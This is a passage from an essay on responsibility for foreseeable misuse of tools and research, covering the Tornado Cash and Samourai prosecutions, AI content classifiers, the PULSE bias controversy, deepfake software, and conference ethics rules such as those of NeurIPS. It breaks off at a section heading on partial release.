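Courts have also begun to punish developers of some privacy tools. Payments in the cryptocurrency Ethereum appear on a public ledger, so anyone who knows your address can see what you spend. Tornado Cash hides the connection between addresses. Users pay a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits without revealing which. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said he had used it to donate to Ukraine, and North Korean hackers used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars.

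Samourai Wallet was a Bitcoin app that mixed several users' payments in one transaction. Users kept control of their coins, but the developers charged fees and ran the server that coordinated the mixing. US prosecutors said more than $237 million in criminal money passed through the service.

| Developer | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alexey Pertsev, Tornado Cash | Money laundering, in the Netherlands | Convicted in May 2024 and sentenced to five years and four months; appealed |
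| Roman Storm, Tornado Cash | Conspiracy to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, in the US | Convicted of the third charge in August 2025; the jury could not agree on the others |
| Keonne Rodriguez, Samourai Wallet | Conspiracy to launder money and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, in the US | Pleaded guilty to the second charge; sentenced to five years in November 2025 |
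| William Hill, Samourai Wallet | The same as Rodriguez | Pleaded guilty to the second charge; sentenced to four years in November 2025 |

Storm asked the judge in September 2025 to overturn his conviction. Because the jury deadlocked on the other two charges, prosecutors could try him on them again. A Dutch court released Pertsev with an electronic tag in February 2025 while he prepared his appeal. A third Tornado Cash developer, Roman Semenov, faced US charges but had not been arrested when Storm went on trial.

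None of the US convictions was for publishing code alone. The money-transmitting charge covers people who knowingly move criminal money, and prosecutors relied on what the developers did after releasing the code. Storm and his partners ran the website most people used to reach Tornado Cash, and prosecutors argued that they could have added checks there. The Samourai developers, Rodriguez and Hill, had encouraged criminals to use their service. But US Treasury officials had told prosecutors in 2023 that an app that never holds its users' coins was probably not a money transmitter. Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty, so no jury considered that argument in their case.

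In the Dutch case, Pertsev argued that nobody could stop criminals from using Tornado Cash because its central programs could no longer be changed. The court replied that its makers were responsible for how it worked and should have built in a way to act against abuse. An American appeals court treated the same fact differently, ruling in November 2024 that the US Treasury could not impose sanctions on the unchangeable programs because something nobody controls is not property. The two courts were applying different laws, but giving up control of a program might protect a developer in the United States and remove a defence in the Netherlands.

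Two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior US Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime, and that the department would not bring new charges of this kind against developers of truly decentralised software who never control users' money. This should reassure someone who publishes an encryption library and has no further role in its use. It is less reassuring for someone who also runs a service, and a later administration can change the policy.

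### Do the same arguments apply to AI models?

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a fraudster's emails, but a language model can write them and, as an agent, send them too. Encryption can also be a weapon, as in ransomware, but in most crimes it conceals evidence that police may find elsewhere, such as on a seized phone. A model can supply a skill the criminal lacks. This difference is a good reason to put obstacles in a model even if one opposes them in a messaging app.

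The security argument is also much weaker for hosted models. An escrowed key creates a new danger, because a thief can use it to read innocent people's messages. A classifier that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent does not make other customers' data easier to steal, and if it fails, the user gets the answer they would have got without it.

Monitoring accounts puts innocent users at risk, because someone could steal or demand the conversations a provider keeps. Abelson and colleagues mention that Chinese agents broke into a Google database of surveillance targets. A list of customers whom an AI company suspects of planning crimes would be similarly attractive to intruders.

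The provider of a hosted model can already see and block requests, whereas the maker of an end-to-end encrypted app cannot read the messages. Running a classifier on a hosted model is therefore more like scanning unencrypted mail on a server than scanning a private phone. But if people run models on their own devices, a compulsory classifier that reported their private questions to a company or government would be open to nearly all the objections in *Bugs in our Pockets*.

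Criminals can switch models too, but they usually give up more than they would by switching encryption tools. An old, free encryption library can protect a message as well as the newest app, while someone who leaves the best hosted model for an open-weight one may be at a temporary disadvantage because its abilities are several months out of date.

The argument about hostile gatekeepers applies to machine learning almost unchanged. The classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents could also block questions about organising a protest, and the provider's monitoring could identify who asked. Governments can intervene quickly, as the US did when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5.

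### When security helps the oppressor

Sometimes the operator of a system is the one misusing it. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, ask whom security research makes more powerful, a question that the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway had raised about his own field. They imagine a state that uses face recognition against peaceful protesters:

1. The protesters wear masks, and the state adopts methods that recognise partly covered faces.
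2. The protesters wear clothing with patterns that confuse the software. The state responds with a newly published toolkit for defending models against such tricks.
3. The protesters try specially made glasses, and the state turns to recognising people by their irises or the way they walk.

Researchers would normally count each of the state's improvements as a success for security. The software cannot distinguish a protester in a mask from a bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other.

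Privacy protection can have a similar effect. Membership inference is an attack that reveals whether a record was in a model's training data. Albert and colleagues point out that people could use it to find out whether a face recognition company had used their photos, and perhaps to sue. Differential privacy makes this attack harder, which protects people in the training data from strangers but makes it harder for them to prove they are in it.

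Albert and colleagues propose that toolkits record how people use them and shut down if they detect misuse or tampering. They also want companies to turn away customers with poor human rights records and refuse to help a government harden its system against protesters. They admit that voluntary measures have done little to stop authoritarian governments from abusing commercial spyware.

Refusing a customer seems the most practical of these ideas, because it doesn't require software to recognise oppression. A government that has the source code can remove an off switch, and records of use may help an oppressive operator who controls them. A company that could disable the software remotely would have more influence, but hospitals and election monitors that relied on the same software would have to trust the company.

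### Who decides what counts as misuse?

Cryptographers can define a repeated nonce as misuse without knowing anything about the user, because repeating it damages a dissident's security in the same way as a bank's. But someone has to judge the purpose of a use to call it deliberate misuse, and the people best placed to enforce that judgement may not be the ones the public would choose. Anthropic writes the rules its classifiers enforce. A British minister can order a company to preserve access to data without publishing the order. The leaked Irish proposal would leave more of the decision about scanning to messaging companies.

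Almost everyone agrees that some uses are wrong, such as sharing images of child abuse or helping a stranger make nerve gas. Reasonable people disagree about many others, such as testing a company's software for weaknesses without its permission. They can also disagree about who is committing the misuse. A police force may say it is protesters who defeat face recognition, while the protesters would say it is the police.

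The European Parliament's position on scanning suggests a partial answer. It would limit searches to particular users and to material already known to be illegal, with a judge's approval in advance. An AI provider refuses far too many requests to ask a judge about each one, but it could publish its rules, let outsiders review them and give customers a way to appeal.

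## Are researchers to blame for misuse they could foresee?

In June 2020 an image tool turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into a sharp portrait of a white man. The tool was PULSE, by Sachit Menon and four colleagues at Duke University. PULSE turns a tiny picture of a face into a large, detailed one with the help of a generator, a model that converts a list of numbers into a realistic face:

1. PULSE picks a list of numbers at random, and the generator turns it into a face.
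2. PULSE shrinks that face and compares it with the blurred picture.
3. PULSE adjusts the numbers to bring the two closer, and repeats the process until they match.

The result is a guess, because many different faces shrink to the same small picture and PULSE returns whichever one its search reaches. If the blurred picture is 16 pixels wide and the new one is 1,024, each original pixel has to become 4,096 new ones (64 × 64). The generator came from the chip company Nvidia and had been trained on photos of mostly white people.

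The Gradient documents the argument that followed. One Twitter user put a public demo of PULSE online on 19 June, and another posted the Obama picture the next day. LeCun said the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on photos taken in Senegal. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, objected that biased data are not the only cause of such harms. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that with one common way of measuring error during training, almost everyone would look white even if the data covered the whole American population. If so, researchers share control over the bias, because deployers can replace the data but often adopt the method unchanged.

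LeCun wrote that bias was a concern for "Not so much ML researchers but ML engineers", because it does more damage in a product than in an academic paper. Michael Rovatsos replied that when people learned that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, they didn't leave the problem to refrigerator manufacturers. Others defended LeCun, arguing that researchers need the usual datasets, flaws included, to compare their results with earlier work. One commenter thought that researchers who point out the bias can't be held responsible for every later use.

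Deb Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, could not understand why the head of an industrial laboratory would not acknowledge that research sets norms for engineers. LeCun told The Verge that he had never denied this, and mentioned several fairness and safety groups he had helped set up. His clarified position is easier to defend than his tweet, because research can shape what engineers do even if most of the harm occurs in products.

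PULSE's creators added a section on the bias to their paper, along with a model card. They also warned on the project's page that PULSE generates faces of people who do not exist and cannot identify anyone from a blurred picture. That warning addresses a worse misuse than the Obama portrait. A detective could run a blurry security-camera frame through PULSE and search for whoever resembles the result.

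### Four kinds of responsibility

People who argue about whether researchers are "responsible" often mean different things by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes between who helped cause a harm, who was at fault, and who is liable to be punished or to pay compensation. In tool design, it also matters who should reduce the risk from now on. Suppose a thief exploits the default IV in pyaes to read a company's files.

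| Kind of responsibility | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whose actions contributed to the harm? | The maintainer who wrote the default, the programmer who relied on it and the thief |
| Blame | Who acted wrongly? | The thief, and perhaps the maintainer or the programmer, depending on what they knew or should have known |
| Liability | Who has to pay or accept a penalty? | Whoever the law or a contract says, sometimes even without fault |
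| Duty | Who should make such harm less likely in future? | Anyone well placed to do it, including people who did nothing wrong |

Blame doesn't require an intention to do harm. The philosopher Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, applies the ordinary categories of recklessness and negligence to research. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one without realising it when they should have. For example, someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer is negligent if they never think about how to contain the fire, and reckless if they think about it and decide not to care.

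Both definitions require the risk to be unreasonable. A driver who speeds through a city to get an injured person to hospital can foresee an accident just as well as one who speeds for fun, but we judge them differently. So a researcher who could foresee a misuse isn't necessarily to blame for it. Blame also depends on how bad the misuse would be, how hard it would have been to prevent, and what good the work does.

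Trail of Bits calls the original default in pyaes and aes-js an understandable mistake by a maintainer who wanted to make the libraries accessible, but criticizes the refusal to fix it. The maintainer was at worst negligent until a user reported the problem in 2022. After that, the maintainer knew about the danger, so leaving the default and the README unchanged looks reckless.

### When someone else makes the harmful choice

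The physicist Percy Bridgman made the classic case against special responsibility for scientists in *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1947). He observed that nobody expects a miner of iron ore to make sure that an enemy never gets scrap iron from the ore. On this view, the people who decide what to do with the iron should answer for how it is used.

One reply is that blaming one person doesn't reduce the blame due to another. Douglas's short essay in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* considers research that makes viruses more dangerous. Someone who released such a virus would be most to blame, but the scientists who had published the method might also be to blame, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee. Bridgman's comparison also depends on the fact that iron has many uses, and it would be less convincing if applied to a manufacturer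 of detonators.

The argument is even weaker for mistakes, but it still has some force. A company that stores private keys is responsible for checking how it encrypts them, and a README doesn't remove all of that responsibility.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when many people contribute. Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in a 1996 essay on accountability and computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends the analysis to machine learning. In the case of the Obama portrait, Nvidia supplied the generator, the Duke researchers built the search tool, a stranger put that tool online and another uploaded the photo. Each of them could reasonably say that the result depended on somebody else.

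Cooper and colleagues think the problem is especially bad for pre-trained models, which large companies release for general use and others adapt to particular tasks. A model that is adequate in general can still be harmful in a particular application, and its creator may be partly to blame if they never said clearly what it was for. Cooper and colleagues think tracing such harms is technically difficult but not impossible.

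They also warn against making "the human user" a scapegoat. A company can blame a customer for misusing its product even though the interface was unclear or the company itself encouraged unrealistic expectations. Their example is accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature. The word "misuse" can thus hide a design fault, just as the word "bug" can make one sound like something nobody caused.

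When everyone shares a little of the blame, victims may end up with no one to compensate them. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest strict liability for some harms, under which the party best placed to prevent the harm pays even if nobody can prove fault. That would give toolmakers or deployers a reason to be careful without anyone having to decide how much blame each deserves.

### Can researchers predict how others will use their work?

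Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, doubted that researchers were to blame for misuse they could foresee. In his 1947 lecture *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), he said that knowledge was the only product of sound research a scientist could be sure of. He did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but thought this had achieved very little in the past and would achieve little in future. He thought a scientist's true responsibility was to the "integrity and vigor" of science.

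In the same lecture, Oppenheimer said that physicists "have known sin" and that the physics behind the bomb had come straight out of their laboratories and journals. He evidently thought physicists had something to regret even if they could not have predicted how their work would be used. But the scientists who discovered the neutron in 1932 were in a different position from those who worked on a bomb in 1944, because only the second group knew what they were making.

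The best reply is that researchers need to foresee only what a reasonable person in their field would have thought of, which is the standard Douglas proposes. She argues that this is easier to establish for scientists than for most people, because they belong to close communities that constantly discuss what their work implies. Scientists also predict uses for their work whenever they want funding or publicity. In its press release for PULSE, Duke suggested applications in medicine, microscopy, astronomy and satellite imagery. Researchers who could foresee those uses could also have foreseen that someone would try the tool on a blurred photo of a suspect.

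Sometimes only the researchers can foresee a danger and judge whether it is real. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe worked through the physics and found that this was impossible.

What counts as foreseeable also changes. Cooper and colleagues point out that a kind of error can seem inevitable until someone invents a way to catch it, after which it seems careless. Few people would have expected a model card with a face-processing paper in 2010. By 2020, Mitchell and colleagues' proposal for model cards was over a year old, and one of its examples was a smile detector with much the same limitations as PULSE.

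Almost any misuse seems obvious once it has happened, so the fairest evidence that a researcher could have foreseen it is a warning from before the harm, such as the 2022 report about aes-js. Without such a warning, critics should be able to say what the researcher could have read or tested at the time.

### "Someone else would have published it"

Science for Peace, a group of scientists who worry about how research is used, says one objection it hears is that nobody can "undiscover" nuclear fission. Machine learning researchers can similarly argue that if several groups are close to the same result, one group's silence will delay it by a few months at most.

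Sometimes someone else would have published the method anyway, which weakens the case for keeping it secret. It does much less to excuse the way someone publishes it. Even if another programmer would have written an AES library for JavaScript, that programmer might have made the IV compulsory. And if the excuse worked in general, ten groups racing to publish something dangerous could each point to the other nine, and none would be to blame.

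The form in which a technique is published can affect how much it is misused, as face-swapping software shows. The technique was already public, but according to the project page of FaceSwap, a popular open-source program, hardly anyone outside universities used it at first because the code was confusing and scattered. Then one person assembled the pieces into something that worked, and people immediately used it to make what the page calls inappropriate content.

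*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), by David Gray Widder and colleagues, reports interviews with people who worked on an open-source deepfake program. Developers often explained their responsibilities by saying that the technology was inevitable and neutral. They also appealed to "Freedom 0", the free software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. These beliefs influenced what they thought they could do about harm and whom they blamed for it.

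Widder and colleagues place harms on a scale, from those caused by how a program works to those caused by how people use it. Open development is good at finding the first kind, since anyone can inspect the code and report a fault, but it offers little protection against the second. If a face-swapping program gives an actor the wrong skin tone, volunteers can fix the bug, but there is no bug to fix when someone uses the program to put a classmate's face into a pornographic video.

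### Is a tool ever neutral?

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) argues that technical ideas regularly have built-in tendencies to give some people more power and others less. Rogaway, a co-designer of the SIV cipher, was writing two years after Edward Snowden revealed how extensively American and British agencies monitored the internet. He rejects the view that a tool does nothing until someone picks it up, which would seem to leave the moral questions to the user. Cryptographers choose which problems to work on, even if they treat their field as a set of puzzles.

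He supports this by comparing two papers from the early 1980s. One, by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, gave cryptographers a rigorous way to define secure encryption. The other, by David Chaum, proposed a way to hide who was sending email to whom. Researchers have cited the two papers about equally often. But Rogaway found that the ten most-cited papers building on each had appeared in entirely different venues, with those building on Chaum's mostly outside the main cryptography conferences. In Rogaway's view, the field had pushed aside work with obvious political implications. He argues that lack of rigour doesn't explain the split, because researchers later showed that Chaum's approach could be made just as precise.

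Ten papers are a small sample, and academic fashion could also explain some of the difference. But his general point applies to tools. The default IV steers users towards insecure encryption, and PULSE's generator steered every blurred face towards a white one, so neither tool was neutral. A very general method is closer to neutral, though its inventor still decides what to demonstrate it on. The media scholar Fabian Offert asked why the Duke researchers had used faces at all, since their method could in theory sharpen pictures of almost anything, and suggested vacuum cleaners as an alternative.

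### Do the benefits of research excuse the harm?

Rogaway thinks scientists neglect their social responsibilities mainly because of extreme optimism about technology. If innovation makes life better on the whole, good research contributes to society, and its benefits outweigh the harm from occasional misuse. Bridgman thought scientists needed complete freedom to understand nature, and that any artificial limit on their tools or subject matter was "unthinkable".

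Douglas answers that nobody treats knowledge as more important than everything else. The best way to learn how industrial chemicals affect children would be to expose some children to them under controlled conditions, but we don't allow it. Once we accept that limit, we are treating knowledge as one good among several, and scientists have to weigh it against the others.

Even when a tool does much more good than harm, the total can be the wrong thing to look at. Suppose a library does 100 units of good and 10 units of harm, and a change would sacrifice 1 unit of the good to prevent 6 units of the harm.

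| | Good | Harm | Cost of the change | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library as it is | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Library with the change | 100 | 4 | 1 | 95 |

Both versions do far more good than harm, so their overall benefit can't justify choosing the worse one. The result would be different if the change also reduced the good by, say, 20 units. Many safeguards against deliberate misuse do reduce the good, because they also hinder honest users.

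### Would a duty to think about misuse smother research?

One participant in the PULSE dispute complained of hearing plenty of anger but no practical advice. Good data are expensive, and if every researcher had to collect a representative dataset, much useful work would never happen. A doctoral student with an idea for sharpening images, for example, usually can't afford to photograph a representative sample of the world's population first.

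Another participant replied by listing steps that cost no money. Researchers could give underrepresented groups more weight in training, measure how different weights affect accuracy and bias, report the remaining bias, and say what an engineer would need to change before using the method in a product. These steps take time, but they add little to a project that already involves months of experiments, and the researcher can still publish.

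Douglas expects most research to continue under the duty she describes, though sometimes more slowly. She also thinks scientists would have less freedom if they refused the duty than if they accepted it. If they left the consequences to other people, those people would need to understand every stage of a project and have the authority to change it, because important choices come up throughout. Few researchers would enjoy working under such supervision. In the 1970s, biologists who worried about the risks of combining DNA from different organisms paused some of their own experiments until they had worked out precautions.

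A more serious difficulty is that blame can discourage researchers from looking for problems. A model card that lists a possible misuse is written proof that its author foresaw it. If critics blame only researchers who knew about a misuse, researchers are safer not looking for one. The idea of negligence partly solves this, because someone who never looks can be as much at fault as someone who looks and ignores the result. Critics could help by crediting honest documentation, as The Gradient did when it praised the response of PULSE's creators.

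### Do unpaid programmers owe their users anything?

In *Cryptography Engineering Has An Intrinsic Duty of Care*, a post on the blog Dhole Moments on 25 February 2026, Soatok argued that researchers who publish cryptography for others to use have a duty of care. The phrase comes from law, but Soatok means a moral duty. Encryption lets people use systems they would otherwise be foolish to trust, such as a stranger's wireless network, and they usually can't check whether the encryption itself is trustworthy.

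Soatok asks for three things as a bare minimum:

- **Boring code.** A reviewer should find it obvious that the code is secure. An attack that needs 2⁶⁴ attempts is too close for comfort, because a government could carry it out. One that needs more than 2¹⁰⁰, or at least 69 billion times as many, is boring.
- **Clear goals and assumptions.** "We encrypt data" is not enough. Developers should say which attacks they mean to prevent, how, and what they take for granted.
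- **Honesty about maturity.** Someone who writes a cipher for fun should not submit it to the sites where programmers look for packages, and should consider marking the project as archived.

Soatok's complaint is partly about developers who dismiss a reported attack as "outside our threat model", meaning that they never promised to stop it. These developers have not published a usable description of what they do promise, so users have to infer it from the advertising. By contrast, when a friend pointed out a risk in Soatok's own project, a directory of public keys, Soatok added it to the project's published list of risks and marked it as unresolved. The risk was that an attacker with the right secret key could use the project's feature for cancelling stolen accounts to lock someone out permanently.

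Many volunteers disagree. purplesyringa's view that no one owes you supply-chain security was about attacks on a registry of Rust packages, not a reply to Soatok, but the same principle applies, that someone who gives code away has made no contract with the people who use it. In *Unsolved Security*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) asks how to find security experts for the right projects and support them "forever", and concludes that open source as it works now is not the answer. A large company that builds a product on a hobbyist's code saves money and can afford to check the code.

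The volunteers are right that publishing something for free doesn't commit anyone to years of unpaid maintenance, but they still shouldn't let people go on believing something false. The maintainer of aes-js and pyaes has not updated either library since 2018. That would be acceptable if the README included an instruction to supply your own IV, or a notice at the top that the code is unmaintained, either of which would take a few minutes to add.

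Soatok also holds experts partly responsible, arguing that most people use insecure cryptography because specialists failed to give them secure alternatives. A volunteer who found the respectable AES libraries too confusing and wrote a simple one was at least trying to meet a real need.

### Four cases

The arguments so far suggest four questions about a foreseeable misuse: how easy it was to foresee, how severe the harm would be, how easily the toolmaker could prevent it, and how much control the toolmaker has. The table applies them to a default IV, PULSE, a face-swapping program and a general training algorithm. The training algorithm is Adam, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014. Researchers have used it to train models of almost every kind.

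| | Default IV | PULSE | Face-swapping program | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How foreseeable? | Very: cryptographers have long known the danger, and a user reported it | Fairly: others had already found bias in face software | Almost certain: sexual images made the technique famous | Only in the sense that someone will misuse almost anything |
| How severe? | From nothing to the theft of private keys | Usually an insulting picture, but possibly a wrongful arrest | Often serious and lasting for the victim | Anything from trivial to catastrophic |
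| How cheap to prevent? | A few lines of code or text, though existing programs may need changes | Cheap to test and warn, expensive to retrain | Cheap to discourage, but very hard to prevent | No known way |
| How much control? | Complete over the default and the README | Over the paper, the examples and the choice of generator | Over ease of use, help and documentation, but not over copies | Over the published settings, but not over what people train |

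The default IV is the clearest case. The maintainer had a duty to remove it, or at least stop recommending it, and deserves some blame for harm to people who followed the README after 2022. But the maintainer isn't responsible for every insecure program that includes aes-js, since some have worse faults of their own.

PULSE's creators should have tested it on a wider range of faces before releasing it, and warned from the start that its portraits were imaginary. Their fault was minor, and they corrected it. If a detective now ignored the warning and arrested someone who looked like a PULSE portrait, the detective and whoever allowed the tool to be used in the investigation would bear most of the blame.

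The face-swapping program is the hardest case because the harm is severe and predictable, but the developers have little control over how people use it. Anyone can delete a filter or a watermark from open-source code. Developers do decide how much skill the program requires, however, and many people who make sexual images of others without consent have little technical skill. Removing the last technical obstacles therefore increases this misuse more than publishing the underlying method did. A developer who removes them knowing how people use the program is partly to blame, unless the benefit to film-makers, satirists and researchers is large enough to justify the risk. I find it hard to see how a free one-click version could meet that standard, though a version that requires some expertise might.

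Kingma and Ba are not to blame for a deepfake just because someone used Adam to train the model that made it. No version of Adam trains only harmless models, and withholding it would have slowed medical research as much as fraud. They owed their users sensible settings and a clear description, since a mistake in either could have wasted the time of thousands of people. Their paper recommends values for all the settings, and many software libraries use them as defaults.

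### A duty to design well without blame for every misuse

A toolmaker can fail in this duty without causing any harm. The default IV in aes-js, for example, does not harm a programmer who never reuses a key. It is still bad design, because the maintainer could not know that a particular programmer would be so careful.

A toolmaker can also do everything reasonable and still contribute to harm. PyTorch's developers, for instance, still let users switch off the safer loader. If someone switches it off to load a stranger's file, the developers have contributed to any harm that results, but researchers' need for the switch is a good enough reason not to blame them.

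The duty can even fall on people who had no part in the harm. Rogaway points out that few of the physicists who campaigned for nuclear disarmament had built the bomb. He thinks cryptographers likewise have an obligation to help curb mass surveillance because they know how to make it harder, even though they did not turn the internet into a tool for it. On this view, machine learning researchers who had nothing to do with PULSE or FaceSwap may still have reason to develop better ways to measure bias or detect fake images.

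Rogaway argues that researchers have a duty to promote the social good as well as avoid doing harm, which is more than most people will accept. A weaker duty is enough for the design of tools. People who publish something for others to use should look for the misuses that their colleagues would expect, prevent those they can with reasonable effort, and say plainly which ones remain. Tobias Brunner did this when he repaired strongMan, and he also published tools for updating old databases and helped warn his users. If a user never installs the update and loses a private key, Brunner will have played a part in the loss, but he won't be to blame for the user's failure to update.

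## What do professional rules and the law require about foreseeable misuse?

Professional codes require researchers to think about foreseeable misuse, but those who don't are seldom punished. The law has stronger penalties, but most apply to companies that sell or deploy a product.

Under the code of ethics of the ACM (2018), an international society of computing professionals, members should protect systems against "accidental and intentional misuse" and make security features as easy to use as possible. They should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often or not deploy it. Where misuse is predictable, the best option may be not to build the system.

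Taken literally, that last piece of advice would rule out almost every general tool, because somebody will predictably misuse it. But the word "may" leaves room for judgement, as one of ACM's fictional cases shows. A medical researcher has built a tool that links anonymous genetic tests, diagnoses and social media posts, and wants to publish its code so that others can find bugs. ACM advises the researcher to consult the ethics board first, because the linked data could identify the patients, and to consider sharing the code only on request.

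ACM can discipline members who break the code, but researchers who never joined have nothing to lose.

### What NeurIPS and ICML ask of authors

Conference rules have more force, because researchers need to publish. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tells authors to consider foreseeable harmful uses of their work, including misuse (NeurIPS, 2026). It expects them to include safeguards when they release high-risk models, and it refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It can reject a paper that breaks these rules, revoke its published status or inform the authors' employers.

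NeurIPS also requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers without one before review. Authors must state whether they discussed possible harms, such as those from intentional or unintentional misuse, and whether they have safeguards for releasing a risky model. Answering "no" with an explanation is generally not a reason for rejection.

Under the guidelines, someone who improves image generators should mention deepfakes if they see a direct path to them, but someone who designs a general training algorithm need not. Kingma and Ba's paper on Adam would therefore have needed no such disclosure, while a paper presenting a face-swapping method would.

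ICML requires an impact statement in every paper, but offers a ready-made sentence for authors who see no consequences that "must be specifically highlighted here". It warns them that this sentence will be visible if someone later flags the paper. Ethics reviewers can only comment, but the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. ICML's *Research Ethics* asks for a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with the work, but authors need not fully address "unforeseeable or speculative" uses of general methods. Neither provision clearly covers a general method with one obvious misuse, so authors have to decide for themselves whether the risk is direct.

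### The 2020 experiment

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 accepted papers. The table shows the subject areas at the two extremes.

| Subject area | Authors who opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
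| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

NeurIPS had allowed statements in very theoretical papers to read only "not applicable", but three-quarters of them contained more. It is less reassuring that statements on computer vision, the field that produces face recognition, averaged 166 words, while those on language averaged 223. The language average excludes the longest statement, which ran to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

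Writing a broader impact statement doesn't seem to have been demanding for most authors. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers, who called the statement a burden although most had spent less than two hours on it. The ethics review that NeurIPS introduced in the same year as the statement affected few papers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 technically strong papers went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

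Even researchers who study attacks on models often don't mention negative effects of their work. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, read 91 of these researchers' papers from the conference. Of the 88 that had a statement, 58 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work, and 43 mentioned no negative effect. Only five discussed the ethics of doing the research itself.

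In 62 of the statements, the authors treated resistance to attack as good regardless of the model's purpose. This count depends on how the four readers interpreted short texts, and two of them had already criticised the same assumption in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which gives the example of face recognition used against protesters. The number of statements that mention no harm is more reliable evidence.

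In 2021 the chairs replaced the compulsory section with a checklist because authors wanted clearer guidance and more flexibility. NeurIPS presented the checklist as building on the statements. Ashurst and colleagues note that some authors investigated the ethics of their work thoroughly, and that a first attempt with little guidance is a poor test of the idea. The statements also don't show whether anyone changed a design or withheld a model as a result.

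Later evidence suggests that recognising a danger does not stop researchers from releasing the tools. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers about AI agents that attack computer systems. Half released their code or prompts. Of those, 70% acknowledged that the work could be used for harm, compared with 44% of the rest. This may be because researchers who release something dangerous feel more need to discuss the danger.

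### Does computer security offer the right model for publishing?

How much a publication helps criminals depends on what it contains. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses the example of software that imitates a person's voice. A finished program helps fraudsters who have hardly any technical skill. Code or a trained model helps those who can program but could not have done the research. Even a news story may give the idea to fraudsters who had not thought of it.

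Precautions against one of these dangers can make another worse. Publicity about cloned voices might push phone companies to stop callers from faking their numbers, but it also draws attention to the technique. Ovadya and Whittlestone compare the spread of a technique to a ratchet, because researchers cannot take it back once it is easy and profitable to misuse. Delay can still help. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, which made harmful use much less likely.

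They suggest borrowing practices from biological safety, ethics boards for human research and computer security, but warn that these practices may not work well even in their own fields. Computer security has a well-established custom called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and waits for a repair before publishing.

OpenAI drew on this custom in February 2019, when it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 and called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students who reproduced GPT-2 objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, while a software flaw often stays secret for only about a month.

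In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warn against assuming that the comparison between machine learning and software security holds. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, with a fix that removes it completely and reaches users automatically. But when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice to trick a company in 2019, they exploited people's habit of trusting familiar voices. No software update can fix that habit, and if people stopped trusting voices on the phone, that would cause other problems.

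The difference can also be between computers and locks, which are slow and expensive to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had broken the Clipper chip's safeguard, followed the customs of computer security and showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask whether attackers could find the result themselves, whether they could use it, and whether defenders could respond in time. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers who expect a rival to publish anyway instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

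They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. Their analysis leaves out benefits such as medical progress, which could outweigh the loss of security, so it doesn't imply that researchers should withhold all those results.

Coordinated disclosure also requires having someone to notify. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations, notes that a software flaw usually has an obvious owner, but realistic fake video exploits human eyesight, so there is no obvious owner to notify. Researchers could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that work.

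### Partial release

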